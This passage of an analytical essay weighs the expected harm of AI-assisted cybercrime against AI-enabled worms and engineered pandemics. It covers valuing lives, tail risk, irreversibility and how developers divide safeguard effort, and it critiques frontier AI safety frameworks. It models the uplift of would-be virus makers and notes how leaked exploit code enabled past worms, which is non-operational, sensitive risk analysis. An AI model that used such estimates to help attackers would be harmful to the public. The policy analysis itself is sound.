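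With the AI of late 2025, phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. The sizes of the increases are much less reliable than their direction. On the one scenario both groups considered, the human experts expected far more added risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as much. The simulated experts' answers also implied that AI makes state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies less harmful. The researchers think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates.

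Converting a proportional increase in cybercrime into a dollar amount requires an estimate of total losses. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Using a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending, they made their own estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of about $200 billion in losses for individuals, $200 billion in losses for businesses and $100 billion spent on defense.

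AI would therefore add $10 billion a year if it increased cybercrime by 2%, and $100 billion if the increase were 20%. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that nobody could detect a 2% rise in totals this uncertain. Their total is also only a rough guide to profit-driven crime, because it includes some damage from spies and activists, leaves out lost business, and relies on scaling up surveys from two rich countries to the whole world.

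### A model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025) gives the most detailed public estimate for biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considered one threat, a lone person or very small group who makes a virus and starts an epidemic. He then asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10 in 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The table gives his central inputs and, where AI changes them, the new values.

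| Input | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Would then avoid being stopped | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

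He gave a released virus a 20% chance of killing at least 10,000 people, and assumed about 2.5 million deaths if it did. He ran simulations that varied all the inputs, and estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, with the chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

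Multiplying the central inputs by hand gives similar results, a probability of 0.17% before AI and 1.4% after, and makes it easier to see what drives them. The 150,000 PhDs account for about 70% of the risk before AI and 18% after, because many more graduates could succeed with AI.

Righetti assumed that the PhDs are ten times as likely to try as the graduates, since they know more about the option and are more likely to succeed. Dario Amodei believes instead that skilled people are unusually unlikely to want mass death. This disagreement affects the relative increase in risk more than the absolute increase, which determines expected harm. If the PhDs were only as willing as the graduates, AI would multiply the risk by 18 instead of 8, but it would add 1.1 percentage points instead of 1.2.

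Willingness among people without a PhD matters much more. Righetti assumed that it would double once AI made success more likely, and that assumption alone produces nearly half of the added risk. He had little evidence for either the doubling or the starting level. Past plots with unconventional weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1. He also had reason to distrust the public record, which contains about one ricin case every three years in the United States, because some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

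The laboratory condition can at least be tested. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models from mid-2025 did not increase the number of novices who finished, so they fell well short of adding 10 points, though newer models may do better. The figures also don't account for added safeguards.

### Why the frameworks don't use such numbers

Engineers in other industries have made estimates like these for decades. For a nuclear plant, they trace each sequence of failures that could damage the core and combine the known failure rates of the parts. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to apply this method to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors examine an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the assumptions behind every judgment. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

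An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands instead of exact probabilities. This is more honest, but it can make risks hard to compare. Suppose an assessor estimates that a catastrophe has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening each year and would kill between 100,000 and 1 million people. Expected deaths could then be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 a year, so the assessor couldn't tell whether this risk was greater than one expected to cause 1,000 deaths a year.

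The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for preferring capability thresholds. A risk threshold would measure the right thing directly, but developers can't estimate future risks reliably enough to apply it. Testing what a model can do is easier, and better than relying on the computing power used to train it. The difficulty of estimating risk is a fair reason not to base a release decision on a single estimate, but a weaker reason to make no estimate at all when choosing which harms to cover, because a developer has to rank the harms somehow.

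### Putting deaths into money

Governments compare deaths with stolen money by using the value of a statistical life, which is how much people would collectively pay to prevent one death when nobody knows whose death it would be. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. Economists estimate the figure from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, or by asking people directly in surveys.

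The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024 prices, and Britain's transport department values it at roughly £2 million. Righetti used $8.75 million, a 2022 figure from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, his figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year amounts to about $100 billion in annual harm.

People in poorer countries can pay less to reduce their risk of death, so the estimated value of a life is lower there. A pandemic would kill people everywhere, and average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average. If the value of a life fell in proportion to income, it would be about $2 million. Many people reject the idea that a death matters less because the victim was poor, and using one figure for everyone avoids that implication.

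Some economists prefer to count years of life lost, which gives less weight to a disease that mainly kills old people and more to one that kills children.

The $10 million figure comes from small risks to individuals, and it gives odd results when applied to millions of deaths. At that rate, 10 million deaths cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. That total may be too high, since nobody could pay it, but it could also be too low because it leaves out what happens to the survivors when hospitals, schools and businesses stop working.

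Money is an incomplete measure of crime too. Cornwell and Watkins valued the fear, anxiety and depression of British fraud victims at about 60% of their direct losses. If that ratio held elsewhere, $10 billion in losses would mean another $6 billion in distress, not counting any suicides or the harm to people held in scam compounds.

### The break-even probability

A biological attack and ordinary crime add the same expected harm when:

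added yearly chance of the attack × deaths × value of a life = added yearly crime losses

This comparison assumes that AI adds $10 billion a year to crime losses and that each death costs $10 million. An attack that killed 100,000 people would then cost $1 trillion. The two expected harms are equal if AI raises the yearly chance of that attack by 1 percentage point, since 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other death tolls.

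| Assumed deaths | Cost at $10 million each | Added yearly chance that equals $10 billion of crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 100 points, or one extra attack every year |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| 2.5 million | $25 trillion | 0.04 points |
| 10 million | $100 trillion | 0.01 points |

An attack on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo's, which killed at least 13 people, could not match fraud in expected harm, so the case for putting biology first on that basis depends almost entirely on pandemics.

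The next table applies the same price to published forecasts. In most rows, the added chance is the forecast with AI minus the forecast without it.

| Forecast | Added yearly chance | Added harm if 100,000 die | Added harm if 2.5 million die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI matches top virologists | 1.2 points | $12 billion | $300 billion |
| Righetti, laboratory and planning help | 0.9 points | $9 billion | $225 billion |
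| Parry and colleagues, if a trial finds fivefold uplift | 0.4 points | $4 billion | $100 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, half of novices succeed, with safeguards | 0.1 points | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Invented case: a 0.005% risk that AI multiplies by five | 0.02 points | $0.2 billion | $5 billion |

The last row starts from the 25th percentile of the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, so about a quarter of their respondents gave a lower estimate.

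The column for 100,000 deaths is close to a minimum estimate, because most of the forecasts concern epidemics that kill more people than that. If such an epidemic would typically kill millions, the expected biological harm exceeds that of $10 billion of crime in every row except the last. Some of the added chance of an epidemic could come from laboratory accidents rather than attacks, but a developer would presumably want to prevent those too.

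### Which inputs change the ranking

The central case assumes a 0.4 percentage point increase in the chance of a biological attack that kills 2.5 million people, a value of $10 million per death, and $10 billion in harm from added crime. The increased chance of an attack then adds ten times as much expected harm as the added crime. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Biological attack | Crime | Larger harm |
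|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $100 billion | $10 billion | Biological |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $2 million | $20 billion | $10 billion | Biological |
| Crime losses added by AI | $10 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | Equal |
| Added yearly chance | 0.4 points | 0.02 points | $5 billion | $10 billion | Crime |
| Deaths per attack | 2.5 million | 100,000 | $4 billion | $10 billion | Crime |

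The dollar value placed on a life attracts the most objections but affects the comparison least, since it would have to fall below $1 million to change which harm is larger. The other three inputs could each plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and smaller errors can combine. If AI added 0.1 points instead of 0.4, and the attack killed 1 million people instead of 2.5 million, the two harms would be equal.

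Crime is the easiest of the three to bound. AI would have to increase all cybercrime by a fifth to add $100 billion. That is conceivable after the rise in attacks in autumn 2026, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and AI didn't cause all of those losses. The added chance of an attack is much harder to bound.

Most of the published forecasts are medians, but calculating expected harm requires means. Suppose three equally credible experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 1.7%. Righetti's 12,000 extra deaths also look like the gap between two medians, since 0.9% of 2.5 million is 22,500. His simulations with AI gave a 90% range from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. A lognormal distribution that wide, a common choice for such lopsided estimates, would have a mean about four times its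 median.

Using means strengthens the case for biology, perhaps severalfold, because the highest estimates largely determine the mean. Those estimates are also the hardest to check.

### Catastrophic cyberattack

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can also do catastrophic damage. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that the two worst worms that destroy or lock data both spread in 2017, with WannaCry doing about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers meant it mainly for Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of either could have cost around $100 billion.

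Both worms used attack code that the US National Security Agency had written, and both appeared within two months of an unknown group leaking it. This is good evidence that the main obstacle to such attacks was writing code that takes over common software without anyone clicking on anything. It is also some evidence that people were ready to attack once that obstacle was gone. Individual hackers regularly released large worms from 1998 to 2005, until better security made it too hard for them, and there is nothing comparable in the history of biological weapons.

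In the study's main scenario, AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write this kind of code with three months' work, and anyone can download the AI without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the first major worm attack in a year would then add $1 billion to $10 billion to expected damage. When they asked experts and superforecasters directly about all worm damage, the median answers rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. If the total tripled to $30 billion, for example, AI would have added $20 billion. These figures are rough because only 17 to 21 people answered each round.

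Larger losses would probably require an attack on infrastructure. In a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, hackers damage 50 generators and leave 93 million Americans without power. This costs $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the attackers had to disable only a tenth of the generators they targeted, and doubts that security measures would stop a capable adversary.

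GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* is more skeptical. To do $100 billion of damage, an attack would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any grid cyberattack so far. In the best-known attack, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. Unlike with worms, GovAI finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove. The two positions are compatible because getting into a power company's systems is much easier than cutting off power to a third of the country for a week.

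If an attack costs $100 billion, AI would have to raise the yearly chance of one by 10 percentage points to match $10 billion of crime a year. If it costs $243 billion, the increase would have to be about 4 points. In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, an attack on a major payments system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years, and an increase of 0.3 points would be enough. Counting deaths would lower these figures a little, since 1,000 deaths in a blackout would add $10 billion to its cost.

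| Harm | Added expected harm per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cybercrime | $10 billion | AI raises the world total by 2% |
| Destructive worms | $1 billion to $10 billion, or perhaps $20 billion | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write the code |
| Lone-attacker epidemic | $60 billion to $120 billion | An extra 10 in 100 science graduates can make influenza |

The epidemic row uses the extra deaths estimated by Righetti and his reviewers, valued at $10 million each. The same small group of GovAI researchers produced the estimates behind all three rows, so an error in their approach could affect every row. The first two rows also overlap, because a worm that extorted its victims would count as cybercrime.

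The two catastrophic rows are conditional, and their conditions aren't equally close to being met. In the survey about worms, experts expected AI to reach the necessary level in 2031 and superforecasters expected it in 2029, but both groups answered before Claude Mythos appeared. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative, and they can't rule out that a freely available model as strong as Mythos would already meet the condition. If there is a 90% chance that AI now meets the worm condition and a 20% chance that it meets the biological one, the $10 billion for worms and $100 billion for an epidemic become expected additions of $9 billion and $20 billion. The biological figure would still be larger, but by a factor of about two instead of ten.

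### Does Anthropic's choice follow from its criteria?

Anthropic's criteria prioritize threats with high expected damage, a clear role for AI, some historical support and little warning. The company has thresholds for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

Under these criteria, most of the published numbers support including biological weapons, since adding 0.04 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 million people does as much expected harm as $10 billion of crime. A reader who thinks AI adds less than that could reasonably disagree, and Anthropic hasn't published a number. In February it rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". If that meant 0.5 percentage points a year, the expected harm at 2.5 million deaths would be $125 billion. If it meant 0.01 points, the expected harm would be $2.5 billion, which is within the range for worms.

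Strict thresholds for chemical weapons are harder to justify by expected damage. The ideological attacks in Binder's database, most of which involved chemicals, killed about 16 people a year. If AI made such deaths ten times as common, about 140 more people would die each year, a loss valued at $1.4 billion. That is near the low end of the range estimated for worms. Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones but applies the same thresholds to both.

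If a novel weapon killed 100 million people, an added chance of 1 in 100,000 a year would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year. That would equal $10 billion of annual harm from crime if each death is valued at $10 million. Anthropic's term "highly unlikely" could mean a probability above or below 1 in 100,000.

The criteria support ranking cyberattacks below pandemics, but they don't clearly support leaving cyberattacks out. Worms and ordinary cybercrime together could plausibly add $10 billion to $30 billion in harm a year. Cyberattacks have a long and costly history, so they pass the check against the historical record more easily than chemical and biological weapons do. Anthropic's own models also provide some of the best evidence that AI makes a difference to cyberattacks. Leaving them out was easier to defend in February 2026, before Anthropic had released any evidence about Mythos, than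 in August, when it left them out again.

Anthropic's argument about early warning has some merit. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so a developer gets far more warning of a rise in them than it would of a pandemic. But a worm can spread around the world in hours, and warning from ordinary crime would help little against the first such worm.

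## When should severity count for more than expected harm?

Measured by expected harm, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is as bad as one certain death. Many people think the chance of a million deaths should count for more, and the Frontier Model Forum considers some unlikely risks worth addressing for that reason.

A developer could act on that view in two ways. It could give severe harms more weight, for example by counting a pandemic at three times its expected damage. A common enough crime could still outrank the pandemic. Or it could set a fixed severity cutoff and leave every smaller harm out of its framework. A cutoff needs a much stronger justification, because no number of frauds could then outweigh a pandemic.

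### The dismal theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for extra weight comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up now to protect themselves against an uncertain disaster, and proved that the answer can be unlimited. He called this the dismal theorem. It has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. We have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, which include few disasters or none.
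2. Allowing for every spread that fits the observations makes extreme outcomes more likely. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, our forecast of them has a heavy tail.
3. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, and its value climbs steeply as they approach having nothing.
4. For larger and larger disasters, that value rises faster than the probability falls, so the sum over all possible disasters never settles on a finite number.

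We can see the last step by measuring disasters in halvings of world consumption. On a common assumption about how much people dislike risk, each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If ten halvings are 8 times less likely than five, the worse disaster still adds 128 times as much to the total, because an extra dollar is 4⁵ = 1,024 times as valuable after ten halvings as after five. If each further halving were ten times less likely than the one before, the amounts added would shrink and the total would be finite.

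Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below a survival level, which he derives from the value people place on civilization. His assumptions then give:

share of consumption worth paying = *pV* / (1 + *pV*)

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization, and *V* is the value of civilization per person, as a multiple of what a person consumes now. If *p* is 1 in 200 and *V* is 1,000, people should pay 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If *V* is 100, which is roughly the value of an ordinary statistical life, they should pay 33%. Weitzman argues that the answer depends heavily on *V*, which nobody knows.

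But the formula also shows how much difference the limit makes. When *pV*, the probability of the loss times its size, is small, the payment is almost exactly *pV*. The theorem then gives ordinary expected harm, with a very high value on civilization.

### When the theorem fails

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus thinks real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would cost too much.

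Weitzman's theorem also requires the tail to be heavy enough. Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that severe ones were fairly common. Even with a tail that heavy, the theorem would hold only if people disliked risk about twice as much as Weitzman assumed. It also fails if something limits the damage, as physics may limit how far the planet can warm.

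Nordhaus distinguishes two ways extreme events can affect a decision. Suppose a city is deciding how far from a fault line people must build. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years gives a distance of 100 meters. If planning for rarer and rarer earthquakes gives 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, and the distance never stops growing, there is no best policy. He calls this strong tail dominance. Under weak tail dominance, rare earthquakes change the distance a lot, but it eventually levels off.

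Weak tail dominance describes pandemics better, because a pandemic can't kill more than about 8 billion people. The tail can still add a lot to expected harm. If AI added a 1 in a million yearly chance of human extinction, the expected harm would be 8,000 deaths a year, or $80 billion at $10 million per death. That is close to the $100 billion in the central biological case above, although extinction is 4,000 times less likely than the attack in that case. An analyst who considered only attacks that kill 2.5 million people would miss nearly half the total.

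Weitzman listed biotechnology, pandemics and runaway computer systems among the few threats that might be as bad as extreme climate change. He worried less about biotechnology, partly because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature. But he was discussing genetically modified crops, and his reasoning is less reassuring about someone who designs a pathogen to kill.

### Irreversibility

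British banks adopted chip cards and PINs in the 2000s after years of losses to counterfeit cards. When thieves turned to online purchases, banks added checks there too. Each round cost money, but everyone could learn from it and try something better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for threats to human survival, because nobody would be left to correct the error.

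The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a more general version of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a company is considering publishing a model's weights, which it could never take back. The model would bring benefits of $1 billion in the first six months and $9 billion later, with a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $10 billion − $2 billion = $8 billion on average. But if six months of research would show whether the model is dangerous, waiting is worth 99% × $9 billion, or about $8.9 billion.

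The company can reach this conclusion from expected harm alone if it counts waiting as an option. Caution can also cause irreversible losses. Weitzman notes that money spent on clean technology can't be recovered if the technology turns out to be unnecessary. Releasing a useful medical model later doesn't help patients who died while the developer withheld it.

A bigger difficulty for the frameworks is that society could recover from most of the harms they cover. COVID-19 killed millions, and scientists learned to make vaccines much faster. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, including a teenager whom an extortionist drives to suicide. Extinction or permanent collapse is different because society as a whole loses the chance to do better next time, and the frameworks' numerical severity thresholds are far below that point.

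### Missing institutions

A developer's safeguards might prevent a larger share of the harm from pandemics than from fraud, because there are far fewer other defenses against someone using a model to start a pandemic. The treaty that bans biological weapons, for instance, has no inspectors. A scammer who gets help from a model still has to get past email filters and banks, and the victim may get the money back. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money from their accounts, up to £85,000.

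*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) strengthens the part of this argument that concerns fraud. It points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. Email filters and browsers can detect suspicious patterns that the model doesn't have access to, so it makes sense to leave much of the defense against phishing to them.

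But Narayanan and Kapoor would also rely mainly on companies that sell synthetic DNA, dangerous materials and laboratory equipment to defend against biological attacks, rather than on safeguards in the model. Those defenses would work whether or not the attacker used a model, and regardless of which one. If the institutions needed for these defenses are missing, the best response may be to build them.

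*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) explains why governments have been slow to build these defenses. The work takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, and the paper argues that the American government is poor at it. Restricting a few AI companies is easier. This criticism is fair, but it also means a developer deciding what to do this year can't assume anyone else will stop an attack.

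Institutions that protect people can be missing for less severe harms too. People who pay scammers in cryptocurrency have little protection, and nobody can fully undo the publication of a teenager's private images. If the lack of other protection is a reason for developers to do more, it applies to these crimes as well.

### Everyone at once

Suppose each of a million people has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 this year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost certainly be between $97 million and $103 million, and an insurer can cover everyone for little more than $100 each. If instead there is a 1% chance that they all lose the money together, the expected loss is still $100 each, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay the claims.

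The same is true of hospitals, which can treat 10,000 patients over a year but not in one week. Weitzman similarly distinguishes risks that affect a small part of what a society has from risks that threaten all of it.

Analysts can include many of a disaster's indirect effects in their estimates of damage. If a pandemic fills the hospitals and people with other illnesses die as a result, analysts can count those deaths. Extra weight makes sense only for effects that analysts can't estimate well, such as a general breakdown of government. People also may not think deaths are worse when they happen together. In a 1995 study, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes surveyed people about safety on the London Underground and found that respondents placed no extra value on preventing deaths in large accidents rather than small ones.

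Common crimes can be correlated too. If thousands of scammers use the same model, one new way around its safeguards could help all of them in the same week. A cutoff for single incidents would miss the combined harm. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) criticizes Anthropic's first framework on related grounds, because an attacker could combine several models that each looked safe when tested alone.

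### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome frightens people, they think about how bad it is and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. People would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the risk of a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. The chance rose 99-fold in both cases, but the amount people would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half.

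A framework may have this problem if its list of harms would stay the same after the estimated probabilities fell a hundredfold. That would be true of OpenAI's five criteria, though OpenAI may have chosen them for good reasons rather than out of fear. Sunstein accepts some extra weight on severity. He noted that people also ignore unlikely dangers completely, and in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he defended a limited precautionary principle for catastrophes.

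### How many attacks would justify the spending?

After September 11, 2001, the United States greatly increased its spending on domestic security. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart tested whether this was worthwhile in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They didn't try to predict the number of attacks. Instead, they calculated how many there would have to be for the spending to break even:

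attacks needed per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

They put the extra spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it removed 45% of the risk. For attacks that each did $100 million of damage, such as a successful car bomb in Times Square, the spending would break even only if at least 1,667 a year, or more than four a day, would otherwise occur. They concluded that the spending was excessive.

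Larger attacks would have to happen much less often to justify the spending. An attack that cost $200 billion, about the scale of September 11, would have to happen five times every six years, while a nuclear attack that cost $5 trillion would have to happen only once in 30 years. The method therefore gives severity its full weight in expected harm, but anyone who wants to justify the spending has to say how often such attacks would happen.

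Mueller and Stewart's earlier work on aircraft shows that knowing how severe an attack would be also isn't enough to choose a safeguard. They estimated in 2008 that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while air marshals, who protect against the same hijackings, cost $180 million.

### Tiny probabilities

If severity can make up for any improbability, people can justify any demand by inventing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with a vast number of happy years of life. However unlikely you think he is to repay you, he can promise enough years to make the trade look good.

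Ignoring very small probabilities makes the result depend on how people divide up a risk. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero. Under that rule, twenty models that each add a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe would all pass, although together they add about 1 in 1,000. Weitzman also considers such cutoffs arbitrary.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a deeper problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose you are certain to save one life, and someone offers you a 99% chance of saving ten instead. That seems worth taking, and so does each further offer that multiplies the number of lives by ten and the chance of saving them by 0.99. After a thousand trades, you have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving 10^1000 people. You can avoid ending up with almost no chance of saving anyone only by refusing one of the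 trades, even though each looks good by itself.

Every theory has trouble with very small probabilities of extreme harm, but this matters less for known biological weapons than for threats that a developer calls "highly unlikely" without giving a number. For known biological weapons, the published forecasts mostly put the added risk between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points a year, and people routinely insure their homes against smaller risks.

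### The "normal technology" critique

Narayanan and Kapoor reject multiplying probabilities by harms. They argue that nobody has a solid basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events and no precise model. Forecasts often differ by orders of magnitude. They want governments to favor measures that would help whichever forecasts are right, such as early warning systems, and to avoid restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

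Narayanan and Kapoor also define a "speculative" risk as one that further research might show to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. No measurement could settle the chance of nuclear war in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but they accept that the risk of biological weapons is real. Their criticism therefore applies more to the frameworks' sections on misaligned AI than to those on pandemics. They expect inequality, job losses and concentrated power to matter more than catastrophes if AI develops like earlier technologies.

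*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the risk from AI is more like that of nuclear war than of an asteroid, because it depends on billions of human choices and on adversaries. It adds that an unlikely risk can still deserve priority if the harm is large enough, and treats biological attack as the most concrete example. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes putting speculative risks in a separate, lower-priority category. Its main disagreement is about speed, as the group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make earlier technologies a poor guide.

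The critics are right that an uncertain probability isn't a zero probability. But *AI Is Not Normal Technology* goes too far in suggesting that impact matters far more than probability, since the same argument could justify worrying about any imaginary disaster. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of catastrophe, then nobody can show that catastrophes matter less than inequality. A developer that stops estimating probabilities may also fall back on severity, which is easier to estimate.

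Events in 2026 support parts of both positions. In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI might give attackers a temporary advantage and put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn fits this warning, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for stronger defenses.

### Fairness to people harmed now

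Some people object that it is unfair to neglect today's victims for the sake of people who may never be harmed. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) makes a broad version of this objection, about data centers and AI weapons rather than fraud.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their experiments, published in 2025, included more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but not about how companies divide their staff.

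The philosophical objection is stronger. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that we have to justify our choices to each person affected, and can't simply add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. Suppose a model adds a 0.1 percentage point yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 million people. Each person on Earth then has a small complaint, an extra risk of death of about 1 in 3.2 million a year, while a boy threatened by an extortionist has a very large one.

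However, this comparison depends on whether we consider people's complaints before or after the harm occurs. If the pandemic happens, each of the 2.5 million people it kills will have lost as much as anyone can lose. And a fraud filter that a developer builds today protects people who would otherwise become victims next year, not last year's victims, and we don't know who they are either. They differ from the victims of a possible pandemic in that we can be almost sure they will exist.

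### Which arguments justify a cutoff?

Of these arguments, only irreversibility justifies a fixed severity cutoff, and only for harms from which society could not recover. A developer can weigh ordinary harms case by case because it can correct most of its misjudgments later. It could not correct a misjudgment that led to extinction. A firm rule is also harder to abandon under commercial pressure. Even this rule needs a minimum likelihood, or the developer would have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

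That doesn't justify cutoffs at 50 deaths, $1 billion or hundreds of billions of dollars. Such cutoffs may be convenient for lawyers and managers, but Kasirzadeh finds no rigorous justification for choosing one number over another. Kasirzadeh also warns that a company could argue for a higher number to avoid stricter rules.

Heavy tails and correlation justify only a larger weight for severity. Both suggest that a typical estimate leaves out some of the harm from the worst events. The weight should shrink as analysts include more of that harm in their estimates, to avoid counting it twice.

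When no institution protects people from a harm, that is a reason to add safeguards against it. Such harms could include pandemics, cryptocurrency scams or the extortion of teenagers. But the lack of protection doesn't justify a severity cutoff or extra weight on severity. The arguments against relying on severity don't rule out extra weight for catastrophes, but they count against excluding a harm just because each victim suffers it separately.

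## How should safeguard effort be divided?

To prevent as much harm as possible, a developer should put each new unit of effort where it prevents the most harm. That isn't always on the most damaging harm, because extra effort reduces some harms quickly and others hardly at all. Effort is best divided when one more unit would prevent the same amount of harm wherever the developer applied it.

### The next unit of effort

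A simple model assumes that each unit of effort removes the same share of whatever harm is left:

remaining harm = H × e^(−kc)

*H* is the harm without safeguards, *c* is the effort spent reducing it, and *k* measures how effective that effort is. Each unit of effort removes about 39% of the remaining harm if *k* is 0.5, and about 10% if *k* is 0.1.

Take two invented harms and 10 units of effort to divide between them. For harm A, *H* is 12 and *k* is 0.5. For harm B, *H* is 10 and *k* is 0.1. The next unit is worth *k* times the remaining harm, which at the start is 6 for A and only 1 for B, so the developer should begin with A. After about 3.6 units, the next one does as much good on B as on A, and from then on five sixths of any new effort should go to B. If *c* is the effort spent on A, the best division solves:

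0.5 × 12 × e^(−0.5c) = 0.1 × 10 × e^(−0.1(10 − c))

The solution is *c* = (1 + ln 6) / 0.6, or about 4.7 units for A, which leaves 5.3 for B.

| Effort on A | Effort on B | Harm left from A | Harm left from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 5.5 (in proportion to *H*) | 4.5 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| 4.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 12.0 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

Although B is smaller and harder to reduce, it gets slightly more effort because the returns on A fall so quickly. A developer with only 3 units should put them all into A. Two companies with identical beliefs about risk could therefore divide their effort very differently if one had a much larger safety team.

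Small mistakes near the best division make little difference, but large errors in *H* still matter. A should get 8.5 units if its harm is 120 instead of 12, and only 0.8 if its harm is 1.2. Estimates of the harm from pandemics could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

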